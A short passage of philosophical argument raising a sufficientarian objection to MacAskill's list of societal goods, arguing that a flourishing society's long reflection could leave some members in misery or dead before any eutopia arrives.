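A sufficientarian can also object that the goods on MacAskill's list belong to a society as a whole, and that none of them guarantees that each person has enough. A rich, peaceful and thoughtful society could be on track for a near-best future while some of its members lived in misery. MacAskill could reply that people who lack food or schooling can't take part in reflection, but this gives only an instrumental reason to help them, and a weak one if the reflection would go just as well without them. If it lasted for centuries, many of these people would die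 before it ended, and a eutopia that came later would do nothing for them.
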